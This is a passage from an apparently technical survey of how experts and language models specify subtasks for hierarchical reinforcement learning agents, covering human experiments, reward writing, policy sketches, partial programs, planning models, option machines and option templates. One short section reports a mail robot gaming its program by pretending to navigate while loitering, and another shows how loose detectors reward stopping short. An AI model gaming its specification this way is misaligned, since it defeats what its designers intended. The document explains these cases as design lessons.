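Asking people for options makes sense only if they have something like options to give. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) mathematically defined the best way to divide a set of tasks. Their four experiments suggest that people find the best division without being told to look for one.

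Xia (2021), in *Mathematical Modeling of Human Learning and Decision Making*, describes four further experiments, also published as *Temporal and State Abstractions for Efficient Learning, Transfer, and Composition in Humans*. The experiments tested whether people carry multi-step behaviours over to new problems. Participants saw a shape and had to find which of four keys was right for it. A second shape then appeared, and the right key for that one earned a point. In most of the experiments, the right second key depended on the first shape, so it helped to learn the two presses as a unit. Xia compares this to cooking potatoes by cutting them and then roasting them.

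Participants practised for six blocks, which alternated between two sets of rules, and then did test blocks that mixed old rules with new ones. In the first experiment, one test block combined units from both sets. The 25 laboratory participants whose data Xia analysed chose the right second key on their first attempt more often than chance. Another block kept the familiar first keys but changed all the second ones. Here, first attempts at the second key were right less often than chance, because people tended to press the key that would have completed the old unit.

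The same harmful carry-over appeared in a second experiment without the mixed block in between. When Xia repeated the first experiment online, the errors again followed the old units, but first presses in the changed block were at chance rather than below it.

In the third experiment, each first shape had its own second shapes, so people could choose the second key without remembering the first shape. The signs of multi-step units were weaker than in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant. It is unclear whether people form such units when they have no use for them.

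The fourth experiment attached a familiar second step to a different first step. Laboratory participants did not try the familiar step straight away. But after a wrong press they found the right key more often than when the second step was entirely new, so they could apparently reuse parts of a unit. Online participants did not show this advantage, though they did better overall with familiar second steps than with new ones.

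These results come from people who did reasonably well at the task. Xia excluded about half of the 291 online participants. Most of those excluded did no better than chance on the first shape, which earned no points. Simulated learners with options reproduced the main patterns, but learners without multi-step behaviours did not. Xia chose the simulation settings to match the data because fitting the model to each person's choices was computationally infeasible.

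Harmful carry-over matters to a designer as much as helpful carry-over. Someone who has spent years in one warehouse may list its subtasks when asked about another, so it is sensible to show them the new warehouse first. The experiments also didn't test whether people can describe their options, because participants only pressed keys. A person can have a well-practised routine without being able to say where it starts and stops.

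### Turning wishes into rewards

A button can express what the agent should do but hardly how the person would like it done. Qian and colleagues use ordinary language for both. Their method puts wishes about what to do next into the reward for the high-level policy and wishes about how to do it into the reward for the low-level policies:

high-level reward = task reward collected while option o runs + extra reward for choosing o in state s after the previous option

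low-level reward = pseudo-reward for o + extra reward for action a in state s while o is running

In one of their tests, an agent in a simulated kitchen has to move apples and eggs from a table to the sink. The preference about what to do is that the agent alternates between the two foods, so the high-level reward has to depend on the previous option. The preference about how to do it is that the agent stays away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg. Before the agent has picked anything up, only the current option shows whether it is going to an egg or an apple.

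A language model writes both extra rewards as short programs. It receives the wishes, a description of the task, the parts of the environment's code that define states and actions, a list of the options, and the approximate size of the task reward. The size matters because an extra reward that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large can outweigh the task reward.

Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write eight versions at a time. They discarded any that did not run or that used information the agent does not have. They then trained low-level policies with the remaining versions and kept the ones that still achieved their subgoals. They put the high-level policies through the same process, keeping those that reached a minimum task reward.

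The comparison was with a method in which the model wrote a single extra reward that depended only on the state and the primitive action. Among policies that completed the task, these shares satisfied every wish as fully as possible:

| | Rewards at two levels | Single reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World (deliver one kind of supply before the other, avoid danger zones while carrying) | 69% | 13% |
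| Household kitchen (alternate the food, avoid the stool) | 63% | 0% |
| Salad making (chop the vegetables in a set order) | 93% | 10% |

The single reward was bound to struggle with the first two tasks, because it cannot depend on the previous option. The model often referred to a nonexistent variable for the last delivered item, or tried to infer the item from the agent's position. The salad task is a fairer test, because a single reward could have expressed the order. But the model would have had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one of its attempts succeeded. So named options also make wishes easier to write down correctly.

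Qian and colleagues showed videos of the agents to people recruited online and used 30 people's responses, half for Rescue World and half for the salad task. Participants rated how well the behaviour matched a written wish, from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it. For keeping to one kind of supply, the two-level agents scored 4.76 on average and the others 2.42. For the chopping order, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, as expected, since a single reward can express that wish.

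The raters judged whether behaviour matched a text the researchers had written. For the two-level method, the researchers had also separated "what" from "how". Nobody tested whether people can write such a text about their own wishes or make that separation themselves. The options also came with the task.

### Language models as drafters

Language models have read a great deal about keys, doors and kitchens, so a designer might ask one for the expert's contribution too. In early work, the model only helped to choose among options that already existed. Prakash, Oates and Mohsenin (2023), in *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents*, gave an agent a set of ready-made skills, each with a short description. Before each choice, a language model received the goal and the agent's last two choices, and answered yes or no for every skill. The agent then scored each skill as

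score = the high-level policy's own score + λ × log-softmax(answer)

where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a skill's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The log-softmax only shifts all the answers by the same amount, so at λ = 1 a yes makes a skill e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as a no would.

At the locked door, an untrained agent with four options would pick the one recommended option with probability 2.72/5.72 ≈ 0.48. With correct advice at both choices, it would open the door about once in 4.4 tries instead of once in 16. If the language model recommended a wrong option both times, the agent would need about 33 tries. The weight λ falls to zero by the end of training, so bad advice only slows learning, and the trained agent does not need the language model.

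Prakash and colleagues found that this beat a hierarchical agent without advice in grid worlds and simplified versions of two computer games, and that it also helped a real robot arm rearrange blocks. But in the grid worlds, an agent that simply obeyed the language model did about as well. The advice must have been good, so these tests show little about how the agent recovers from bad advice.

More recent systems give the language model a larger role. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds candidate options by acting at random until one of a few listed facts changes. In an office world, the facts are whether the agent has the coffee or the mail and whether it has delivered them. If the coffee goes from "in hand" to "delivered", the language model labels the behaviour as going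 from the coffee to the office. Once the agent can do this reliably, it stores the policy under that label. When a later candidate gets the same label, the agent reuses the stored policy instead of learning a new one.

So exploration finds the options here, and the language model names and matches them. This still reduces how much the agent has to learn. After learning to deliver coffee and mail separately, the agent learned to deliver both much faster than a 2022 system that didn't use labels. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the model gave the same label to walking from the right ladder to the middle one whether or not the agent had a key, so the agent could use one policy for both cases.

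Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2026), in *Skill-Latent Rewards*, use a language model to propose the subtasks. Their system, SKILL-LR, generates several ways of dividing up a task, trains an agent with each and keeps the one that earns the highest average reward. They tested it on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The best division used these three steps as subgoals. It outperformed a five-subgoal version that added walking to the key and walking to the door as separate steps, and it also outperformed giving the agent only the final goal.

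The Taxi players in 2011 disagreed on nearly the same question, and most of them also combined walking and picking up. The grid-world result shows that a designer can determine by experiment how finely to divide a particular task, though each draft requires a training run. One grid world is not enough to settle the question for tasks in general.

The agent given the three subgoals, and rewards that the language model wrote for each, learned DoorKey faster than an agent with only the task reward. The agent with only the task reward eventually caught up and in some cases ended up about 5% ahead.

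### What a model's draft leaves out

A language model can describe what keys are for, but not which keys in a particular building are broken. Prakash and colleagues built a grid world in which some rooms held defective keys, and the instructions had to tell the agent which rooms to avoid. An expert would mention this kind of fact without being asked, but a draft that a model writes from a general description will lack it.

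Selecting drafts by reward can also lose any of the person's priorities that the reward leaves out. The 2011 volunteers seemed to care more about survival than points, and their choice of buttons reflected this. SKILL-LR keeps whichever draft earns the most reward, so it would discard a cautious set of subgoals for a reckless one that scored slightly higher.

The newer systems also depend on people more than their descriptions suggest. Yao and colleagues wrote the list of facts whose changes define an option, and in their prompt for the office world they limited the model to a few words for labels. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison criticise handwritten subgoals as brittle, but their SKILL-LR recognises the current subgoal with an image model trained on labels from handwritten rules. The language models worded the subtasks or matched them, but a person still decided what the agent could notice. That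 decision is hard to delegate, because an agent can't stop at "the coffee is delivered" if nothing in its input distinguishes delivered coffee from spilled coffee.

### Checking the draft

Some errors are easy to catch automatically. Qian and colleagues, for example, rejected reward programs that used non-existent variables. Others show up during training, such as a subgoal the agent never reaches. But a policy can pass both tests and still ignore the person's wishes. Even with rewards at two levels, about 30% of the policies that completed the rescue task, and nearly 40% in the household kitchen, didn't do everything the text asked for.

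A person therefore has to look at the behaviour, and the video ratings suggest that people without special training can do this if they have a clear written wish to compare it with. It is less certain whether they can check a list of subgoals before the agent is trained. Qian and colleagues' raters never saw the reward programs, and neither Yao and colleagues nor Shoaeinaeini and Harrison ran a study with users. Of these works, only the 2011 study had ordinary users supply an agent's options. Ten volunteers suggested options and six of the ten taught them, in two simple games. It is an open question whether a nurse or a warehouse manager would notice a subtask missing from a fluent, plausible list.

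Until someone tests this, it seems safer to ask the expert about particular situations than to ask whether the list looks right. For example, under SKILL-LR's handwritten rules, if the agent opened the door and then dropped the key, the subgoal label went back to "pick up the key", although the agent no longer needed it. The image model correctly gave "go to the goal". This mistake would be hard to spot by reading the rules, but easy to spot for someone who was shown a picture of an open door with a key on the floor and asked what the agent should do next.

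The best situations to show are those just before and just after an option should start or stop, and those where two sources of labels disagree. The yes-or-no questions from 2011 would also work on a model's draft. For the ladder policy in Montezuma's Revenge, one would ask whether the way to walk depends on holding the key. It does not, so one policy is enough. A robot that carries coffee might need separate options for moving with and without a full cup, because a full cup rules out the quick route down the stairs.

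When experts disagree with each other or with the model, the designer can test the competing options instead of taking a vote. SKILL-LR's selection step would work just as well on options drafted by people. For example, three Taxi players wanted driving and picking up combined and two wanted them separate, and training on both versions would have shown which helped the agent more. The experts can then spend their time on preferences that the reward does not measure.

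## Writing the options down

Once the expert and the designer agree on the subtasks, someone has to write them in a form the agent can use. The formats range from a bare list of names to a program that fixes nearly every movement. Writing more detail leaves the agent less to learn, but usually makes it harder for the agent to correct for the expert's mistakes.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel from a storeroom shelf, go through a door into an office and put the parcel on a desk, for which it receives a reward of 1. The expert who wrote the robot's options forgot that the door is sometimes shut, in which case the robot has to push the handle. How much this omission matters depends on the options' format.

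### Policy sketches

The shortest format is the policy sketch of Andreas and colleagues, an ordered list of names:

```
take parcel, pass door, place parcel
```

The agent learns one low-level policy per name from the task reward alone. At every step, the policy chooses either a primitive action or a stop action, which passes control to the policy for the next name on the list. Options have no start sets, so each one begins when its turn comes.

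Forgetting the handle does little harm here, because "pass door" has no preset definition and the agent can learn to push the handle as part of it. An unnecessary name is not a serious problem either, since its policy can learn to stop immediately. Both points are inferences from how the method works, as Andreas and colleagues did not test faulty lists. In their maze game, for example, every list described a route that worked, though not always the shortest one.

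In their crafting game, the trained agent completed 89% of the tasks. An agent with a single policy that received the whole list as input completed 49%, so the list was much more useful when each name had its own policy. Andreas and colleagues then tried two new tasks with four names each. Given the lists, the agent completed 77% of attempts without further training. It reached 76% when it had to learn the order of the names by trial and error instead. The expert's list evidently matters most while the agent is still learning the policy for each name.

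### Partial programs

An expert who knows more about the behaviour can write it as a program with gaps. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (1998), built such programs from small machines with four kinds of state. An action state carries out a primitive action, a call state runs another machine, a choice state leaves the next step open, and a stop state returns control to the calling machine. The programmer puts a choice state, as Dietterich explains, wherever they do not know what the agent should do. In the terms of the code repository *programmable-reinforcement-learning*, the expert writes a "partial program" and the agent learns its best "completion". For the parcel, it might look like this:

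```
deliver:
    go_to(shelf)
    grip
    go_to(door)
    go_to(desk)
    release
    stop

go_to(place):
    until at place:
        choose north, south, east or west
        take one step that way
    stop
```

The agent only has to learn the routes. It stores a value for each choice in each combination of environment state and position in the program, and updates these values much as it would for options. Parr and Russell proved that this method converges to the best policy the program allows.

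This program only lets the robot step in four directions, so no policy it allows can open a shut door, however long the robot trains. Adding "push the handle" to the choices would solve the problem, but the expert would have to think of it.

Experts can guard against their own mistakes by letting the agent choose where they are unsure. Parr and Russell tested this in a maze with about 3,600 states and many obstacles. Their program gave the agent four ways of dealing with an obstacle, two that followed the wall and two that backed away first. Following the wall fails at obstacles with a hollow side, while backing away always works but can waste time. The agent learned where to use each one. It took 270,000 iterations to reach a level that flat Q-learning reached after 9 million, and even after 20 million flat Q-learning had not matched the agent's final level.

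*Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2001) made these programs shorter by adding parameters, such as the "place" in "go_to(place)", and interrupts, which let the expert write "clean the camera lens whenever it gets dirty" once instead of after every step. For a mail robot that also patrolled a building, the new language needed nine machines, compared with 63 in the old one. The program also cut the number of values to learn from 307,200 to 15,800. An equivalent program in the old language would have sped up learning just as much, so the advantage of the new language was that it saved the expert effort.

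The mail robot also exploited a gap in its program. Late mail was penalised, so the best behaviour when there was no mail was to wait in the mail room, although Andre and Russell had assumed that the robot should patrol. It waited by starting the routine for navigating to another room and never leaving. When Andre and Russell changed the program to prevent loitering, the robot patrolled as intended but received less reward. A program restricts an agent's choices, but the agent may use the remaining ones in ways the expert did not foresee.

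### Symbolic planning models

A planning model describes what each action needs and what it changes, in terms of facts that are either true or false:

```
take_parcel
    needs:    in storeroom, hand empty
    adds:     holding parcel
    removes:  hand empty

pass_door
    needs:    in storeroom
    adds:     in office
    removes:  in storeroom

place_parcel
    needs:    in office, holding parcel
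    adds:     parcel on desk, hand empty
    removes:  holding parcel
```

A planning program can work out the order of the options, so the expert does not have to write it. Given the goal "parcel on desk", the planner finds that the robot must take the parcel, go through the door and then place the parcel on the desk. If someone moved the desk into the storeroom, the expert would change one line and the planner would leave out the step of going through the door.

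*Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) turns an action of this kind into an option that can start when the action's preconditions hold and stops when its effects hold. If the agent has to learn the low-level policy, this is an option template. The forgotten handle is again harmless as long as the robot can push it, because an agent with a pseudo-reward for "in office" can learn to open the door on the way.

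Other omissions are worse. In a household task that Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, devised, a robot has to pick up a red key, recharge, and go through a locked door. Their imaginary expert makes three mistakes:

- The model allows any key to open the door, so the robot learns to fetch the nearest one, which is the wrong one.
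- The model does not mention the battery, so the robot opens the door and then runs out of power.
- The model has the door still open once the robot is in the room, but the real door closes behind it. The two effects never hold together, so the robot can never complete the action.

Guan and colleagues get round this by using less of the model. They keep only the landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan has to make true, and the order in which these must come about. For each landmark the agent then learns several options that end in different states. When an option reaches its landmark, its pseudo-reward is

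1 + α log p

where p is the estimated probability, given the state it ended in, that this option was the one running. Suppose α is 0.5 and two options for "has key" both fetch the near key. Then p is 1/2 and each earns about 0.65. If one of them switches to the far key, p becomes 1 for both and each earns 1. The high-level policy tries the different options and learns from the task reward which key opens the door.

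This approach solved the household task and two computer games with similar errors in their models, while methods that followed the plan or learned only one option per landmark failed. Tolerating these errors means trying more combinations, and four options for each of three landmarks already give 64. The approach also works only if at least one successful route makes the facts true in the order that some plan in the model gives, and the goal fact is true only when the robot has reached the goal.

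Language models can write planning models too, but they often get them wrong. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), a language model's first drafts solved 46.2% of test problems. When a second model could repair each draft using the planner's error messages, the share rose to 56.5% after one repair and 70.8% after five. Error messages are a good way to find a misspelt fact or an unreachable goal, but they can't reveal that a door locks itself if the planning model leaves that out.

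A robot that relies on wrong preconditions can also cause physical damage. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026) distinguishes three ways of applying preconditions: checking them only when the trained agent acts, enforcing them during training as well, and training the agent's network to predict them.

### Subgoal detectors

To use a planning model, the robot needs a detector, which takes the current state and returns true or false for a given fact, such as "holding parcel". The partial program also needs one, for "at place". Only the policy sketch needs none. The number of facts can be small. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for household robots, uses five: arrived, found, holding, opened and on. But the expert must either write the detector by hand or label examples to train a classifier.

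A loose detector can spoil an otherwise correct set of options. Suppose the subgoal of "place parcel" is "parcel near desk", and the detector returns true whenever the parcel is within a metre of the desk. The robot can carry the parcel that far in five steps and needs four more to put it down on the desk. At γ = 0.9, a pseudo-reward of 1 is worth 0.66 if it comes on the fifth step and 0.43 if it comes on the ninth, so the robot will learn to stop a metre away with the parcel still in its hand. Changing γ would not help, because the option ends as soon as the detector returns true and the robot never practises the last four steps. Dropping the parcel on the floor beside the desk would also earn the pseudo-reward.

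The task reward stays at zero throughout. The high-level policy can learn from this that "place parcel" is no use, but it can't repair the option.

Learning several options per subgoal, as Guan and colleagues do, would not help here either. It works for keys because the robot can reach the far key without first picking up the near one. But a parcel has to come near the desk before it can be on it, so every version of the option would stop once the parcel was near the desk. "Near desk" also breaks their rule about the goal fact.

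A better test is "parcel resting on the desk and hand empty". But a detector can be too strict. If this one also required the parcel to be within a centimetre of the desk's centre, random exploration might never satisfy it. Before training, the expert can look for the easiest way to make each detector return true and consider whether that result would be good enough.

A good detector can make much of the other specification unnecessary. In *Learning Temporally Extended Skills in Continuous Domains as Symbolic Actions for Planning*, Achterhold, Krimmel and Stueckler (2022) gave a robot arm only the on-off state of each light on a game board, where pushing a field switches that field and its neighbours. The agent received a reward for finding options that changed the lights in varied and predictable ways, and it learned a model of what each option did. It could then plan a sequence of pushes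 that turned all the lights off. The lights are an unusually convenient case because they are exactly what matters in the game and it is always clear whether one is on.

### Option machines

A sketch can't express "if you drop the parcel, go back and pick it up". An option machine can. Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines*, write instructions as a machine that reads events from a detector and determines which options the agent may use at each step:

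| Machine state | Allowed option | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | take parcel | Carrying, once the robot holds the parcel |
| Carrying | pass door | Placing, once the robot is in the office; Fetching, if it drops the parcel |
| Placing | place parcel | Done, once the parcel is on the desk; Fetching, if it drops the parcel elsewhere |

The return to "Fetching" is a loop. The expert can also allow several options at once. If the robot also had to collect a delivery slip, the first state could allow both "take parcel" and "take slip" until the robot had both items. This leaves the order open and lets the robot switch between the two options. The current machine state depends on past events, so an option can start or stop because of something that happened earlier. Ordinary start sets and termination conditions don't allow this.

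The agent learns the low-level policies from the task reward, and where several options are allowed it may also learn which to choose. It can learn to push the handle during "pass door", and it can learn details that the instructions leave out, such as how gently to put the parcel down, if these affect the reward. But the agent cannot finish the task if the detector misses an event that the machine requires. If the detector does not register the robot's arrival at the office, for example, the machine never allows "place parcel".

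The expert can add a bonus for each change of machine state. Den Hengst and colleagues give it for any change, which in the parcel example would include dropping the parcel. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the door is ten steps away. At γ = 0.9, the discounted bonus for reaching the office is 0.039, while the bonus for dropping the parcel immediately is 0.1. Until the robot has learned that deliveries are rewarded, the bonus encourages it to drop parcels. A designer who uses loops should give the bonus only for progress.

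Den Hengst and colleagues tested option machines on the crafting and maze games that Andreas and colleagues had used. In the crafting game, following the instructions was enough to complete the task. In the maze, the instructions were incomplete because the detector could tell whether the agent was in a doorway but not whether it was the right one. Some agents learned each option separately and then had to combine them. Others trained on a set of tasks and then faced two new ones. The average reward per episode, without further training, was:

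| Instructions | Training | Sketch | Option machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (crafting) | Options separately | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Complete (crafting) | Other tasks | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Incomplete (maze) | Options separately | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Incomplete (maze) | Other tasks | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Option machines did better in every row, though only slightly in the last. They scored lower with incomplete instructions, but the two games also differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the missing information.

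The sketch agent's 0.05 is hard to reconcile with the 77% that Andreas and colleagues reported for new tasks in the same crafting game. Den Hengst and colleagues' learning curves end at about 1.5 million episodes, while Andreas and colleagues trained some agents for at least 3 million, so the sketch agent may have had too little training. The option machine also had the advantage of a detector that determined when to switch options, which the sketch agent had to learn.

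In a search over settings, a bonus of 0.1 worked best in the crafting game, but agents in the maze did best without a bonus. This is what one would expect with a loose detector, because a bonus in the maze would have rewarded the agent for standing in any doorway. None of the methods succeeded when agents had to learn a single long maze task from scratch.

When the option machine in the table allowed several options, it chose among them by a fixed ranking. On new crafting tasks, this scored 0.86, compared with 0.13 for letting the agent pick the option with the highest estimated value and 0.22 for staying with the previous option where possible. Den Hengst and colleagues suspect that each option also learns part of the behavior meant for the next one. If "take parcel" always comes before "pass door" in training, for example, the robot may learn to head for the door as part of taking the parcel.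 That wastes time in a new task with no door, and a fixed ranking seems to keep the options more clearly separated.

### Models that change during learning

The methods so far leave what the expert wrote unchanged. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, August 2026) describes an agent that corrects its symbolic model as it goes. The model is a map of places and the moves between them, and the agent assumes at first that every move is possible. The agent plans the shortest route, and its low-level policy attempts the first move. If a wall blocks the way, the agent removes that move from the map and plans again.

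Panda and colleagues compared this with a method that explores the whole maze and builds a complete map before it heads for any goal. Both used the same low-level policy, which had already learned to move around in an empty space. The average number of steps before the agent first reached its goal was:

| Maze | Complete map first | Map corrected on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 2,080 | 65 |
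| Medium | 10,412 | 148 |
| Hard | 17,456 | 209 |

Much of this gap comes from the choice of baseline, since a method that maps everything first will necessarily reach its first goal late. But the agent was still ahead after reaching 75 goals in the hard maze, when it needed 58 steps to reach a new one, compared with 70 for the fully trained alternative. Both numbers varied a lot between runs.

The expert can also give this agent a list of possible worlds instead of one model. The agent then chooses moves that are good on average over the worlds its observations have not ruled out. When it knew it was in one of three particular mazes, it needed 46 steps on average, compared with 88 for the agent without this knowledge. A list suits an expert who knows that either the door or the back corridor will be open, but not which one.

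Panda and colleagues tested only navigation, and their agent can correct only the kinds of fact that its map contains. If it met a shut door, it would look for another route rather than learn to push the handle, because its low-level policy no longer changes. It also could not discover that its battery matters. Predicate invention, which adds new kinds of fact to the model's vocabulary, is an attempt to fill this gap. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) combines predicate invention with an agent that learns its own symbolic model and repairs that model whenever a prediction is wrong.

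### Choosing a notation

For a single delivery task, a sketch gives too little guidance, because the robot would still have to find the reward by chance. A partial program is a good choice if the expert is sure of the procedure. Otherwise, a planning model or an option machine leaves the robot more room to correct mistakes, as long as the detectors are sound.

| Notation | What the expert must know | Tolerance of error |
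|---|---|---|
| Policy sketch | The names and order of the parts, for several tasks that share them | High for a missing step, which a neighbouring option can absorb; wrong lists are untested |
| Partial program | The procedure, except at marked choices, and tests such as "at the door" | Low: the agent can never do what the program excludes |
| Planning model, followed exactly | Facts, preconditions and effects, with a detector for each fact | Low: one impossible effect can block the whole plan |
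| Planning model, landmarks only | The same, but it may contain mistakes | Fairly high, if one successful route fits the order and the goal detector is exact |
| Option machine | Which options to allow after which events, with a detector for the events | Moderate: the task reward can improve the options, but a missed event stops progress |
| Model corrected during learning | The places and possible moves, and a way to detect failed moves | High for wrong moves, low for missing kinds of fact |

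## Letting the agent use an option before it has learned it

Agents trained on option templates usually practise every option first and then learn when to use each one. Much of that practice may be wasted, because the agent can't yet tell which options it will need, or where it will be when it needs them. At the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022, Dutta and colleagues presented a method that reverses the order. Their agent first learns when to use options it cannot yet carry out. Whenever it calls one, the simulator moves it straight to a state in which the option has succeeded. The agent later learns to reach that state by itself.

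### The sticky mittens experiment

The method is named after a study that Needham and colleagues, a group of developmental psychologists, ran in the early 2000s. Infants of three to four months can swipe at a toy but can rarely pick it up. The researchers gave some of them Velcro mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens, so they could lift a toy by touching it. After playing this way for ten minutes a day over two weeks, these infants averaged seven reaches in four minutes, while untrained infants averaged five. Dutta and colleagues concluded from this that a learner can benefit from experiencing what a skill achieves before it can perform the skill.

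The evidence from infants is weaker than that suggests. A review by van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), *The sticky mittens paradigm*, covers the original study and 17 later ones. The untrained infants in the original had no extra play sessions, so the trained infants' additional reaches could have come from their parents' encouragement or from more time with toys. A follow-up added a group who watched their parents handle the toys. The infants with sticky mittens increased the share of time they spent reaching and grasping from 12% to 30%, and the watching group increased theirs from 5% to 12%. But the mittens group had started at more than twice the level of the watching group, and later studies reused the same infants for comparison. Only five studies collected their own data on reaching and grasping. Three found a benefit, though not always the same one, and two found none.

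It isn't clear that the mittens need to be sticky. In *Learning to reach with "sticky" or "non-sticky" mittens*, 24 infants trained with one kind or the other for 16 days. By the end, only those with non-sticky mittens touched the toy while looking at it significantly more often than untrained infants did. Van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful test, *A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*, and published their predictions before collecting data on 96 Swedish infants. Over two weeks, the infants went from reaching in about 2.5 of eight trials to reaching in about four. Those who had trained with sticky mittens improved no more than those who had watched their parents or had no training.

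There is better evidence that the training helps infants understand other people's reaching. This is arguably a closer parallel to Dutta and colleagues' method, since their agent uses an option early to find out what it is for and practises the skill separately. The method should still be judged by its own experiments.

### What a template contains

Like an ordinary option, a template has a start set I and a termination condition T. Here, T holds once the agent reaches the subgoal or runs out of time. Dutta and colleagues replace the low-level policy with a distribution P over end states, all of which satisfy T. When the agent calls the template, the simulator draws an end state from P and puts the agent there, which they call teleporting.

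In their definition, P does not depend on the agent's state when it calls the template, but in practice it must, because receiving an axe should not change the rest of the world. Their pseudocode therefore passes the current state to the jump.

The finished agent may not jump, so every jump must be replaceable with real behaviour. Dutta and colleagues arrange the templates in levels, with the longest stretches of behaviour at the top. They then assume realizability, which means that for every template at one level, some policy using only what is available at the next level down satisfies T with probability at least 1 − δ from every state in I. The designer chooses δ, the highest failure rate they will accept. The agent can't check this assumption in advance, so it relies on the expert being right that it can learn the behaviour each jump stands in for.

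### Getting the gem

Their clearest example is a version of the crafting game that Andreas and colleagues used for policy sketches. The agent moves around a 12 × 12 grid that contains wood, iron, workshops and obstacles. It has four moves and a "use" action, and it observes the 5 × 5 squares around it and its own inventory. The only reward is 1 for getting a gem, which lies behind stone. To reach the gem, the agent has to make a stick from wood, make an axe from the stick and some iron, and break the stone with the axe.

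The expert supplies this hierarchy:

| Level | Task to learn | Available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get gem | "Give axe" and primitive actions |
| 2 | Make axe | "Give stick", "give iron" and primitive actions |
| 3 | Make stick | "Give wood" and primitive actions |
| 3 | Get iron | Primitive actions |
| 4 | Get wood | Primitive actions |

At level 1, the agent can call "give axe" and have an axe on the next step. It still has to walk to the stone, break it and take the gem, but it can now do this by chance. It then learns from the reward that an axe is worth having.

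At level 2, the agent learns to make the axe. Each episode starts with the level-1 policy, which runs as before until it calls "give axe". The agent now has to make an axe from wherever it is instead of jumping to one, though it can jump to a stick or to iron. It earns a pseudo-reward if it succeeds within the time limit. The agent then returns to the level-1 policy and heads for the gem.

Level 3 works the same way. The level-1 policy calls for an axe, the axe-making policy runs and calls for a stick, and the agent practises making one while still using a jump to get wood. It also learns to fetch iron at this level. At level 4, it learns to collect wood using only primitive actions, which removes the last jump.

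The program tracks unfinished options with a stack, a list in which the most recent entry is handled first. When a policy chooses an option that already has a low-level policy, the program adds the option to the stack and runs it. If the option has no policy yet, the agent jumps. If the option is the one in training, the agent runs the policy learned so far and updates it with the result. Training on an option ends when its average pseudo-reward reaches 1 − δ or when it reaches its episode limit.

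A jump takes no time, so without a correction an axe would seem to take almost no time to make. Dutta and colleagues therefore discount a template by 0.99ᵈ, where d is their estimate of how many steps the real behaviour will take. They set d to 100 for getting the gem, 50 for making the axe and 40 for making the stick, which gives factors of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.67. The expert has to get these estimates right too. If two tools would do the same job and the expert underestimated how long the slower one takes to make, the agent could learn to prefer the slower one.

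### Why start at the top

If the agent had to learn to make a stick before anything else, it would need a policy that worked from any square, with or without iron in its inventory, because it couldn't know which of these situations mattered. In the top-down order, the agent has already learned when to call the stick-making option, so running the higher-level policies brings it to the states where it will need a stick. If its axe-making policy always calls the iron option first, the agent can practise making sticks with iron already in its inventory.

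The states the agent starts from in training can differ from the ones it will face later. While the agent is learning to make a stick, it may still get the iron by a jump, which might leave it standing where it was. Once it fetches the iron itself, it will have to start making the stick from wherever the iron was. The published algorithm does not retrain the stick-making policy for this. That probably makes little difference in a small grid, where the agent practises from many squares anyway, but a slightly different starting position could matter a great deal for a robot arm.

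The agent also avoids learning options it will never use. Suppose the agent at the locked door has ten templates, each of which takes about 256 random tries to carry out for the first time, and only "get the key" and "open the door" are useful. Learning all ten first would take about 2,560 tries, and finding the right pair would take about 100 more, for a total of 2,660. An agent that can jump finds the right pair in about 100 tries and then needs about 512 to carry out those two options, for a total of 612. If the expert had supplied only the two useful templates, both orders would take the same number of tries. So top-down learning helps most when the expert isn't sure which subtasks matter.

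### When a realizable template misleads

The realizability assumption is that the agent can reach the subgoal, but the agent may not end up in the same state as it would after a jump. This difference can cause problems even when every template is realizable.

Suppose a map has enough wood for only one tool, but the agent needs both an axe and a bridge because the gem lies behind stone and water. If the expert writes "give axe" so that it only adds an axe to the inventory, the agent gets the axe without using any wood and may call "give bridge" as well. Both templates are realizable, because the agent could learn to make either tool from any state with wood available. But actually making the axe leaves no wood for the bridge. The level-1 policy has learned a plan that can't work, and the agent will discover this only at a lower level, after it has practiced making the axe.

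The remedy is to include the side effects in the jump, so that "give axe" also removes the wood and iron and leaves the agent at the workbench. An expert who can specify this already knows roughly how the skill works, so writing a template requires more knowledge than it seems to. Cipollone and colleagues' condition of the same name is stricter because it also covers time and reward.

### Results in the crafting game

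Dutta and colleagues counted the episodes until the average reward stayed above 0.8, and compared their totals with those for policy sketches. The totals include every subtask below the one named, and those for templates are averages over ten runs:

| Task | Option templates | Policy sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Make stick | 5,026 | over 1.3 million |
| Make axe | 11,283 | over 2.7 million |
| Get gem | 12,826 | over 3 million |
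| Make bridge | 7,974 | over 1.8 million |
| Get gold | 10,516 | over 2.65 million |

Subtracting one cumulative total from another shows that the agent needed only about 1,500 episodes to learn what to do with an axe, but more than 11,000 to learn to make one.

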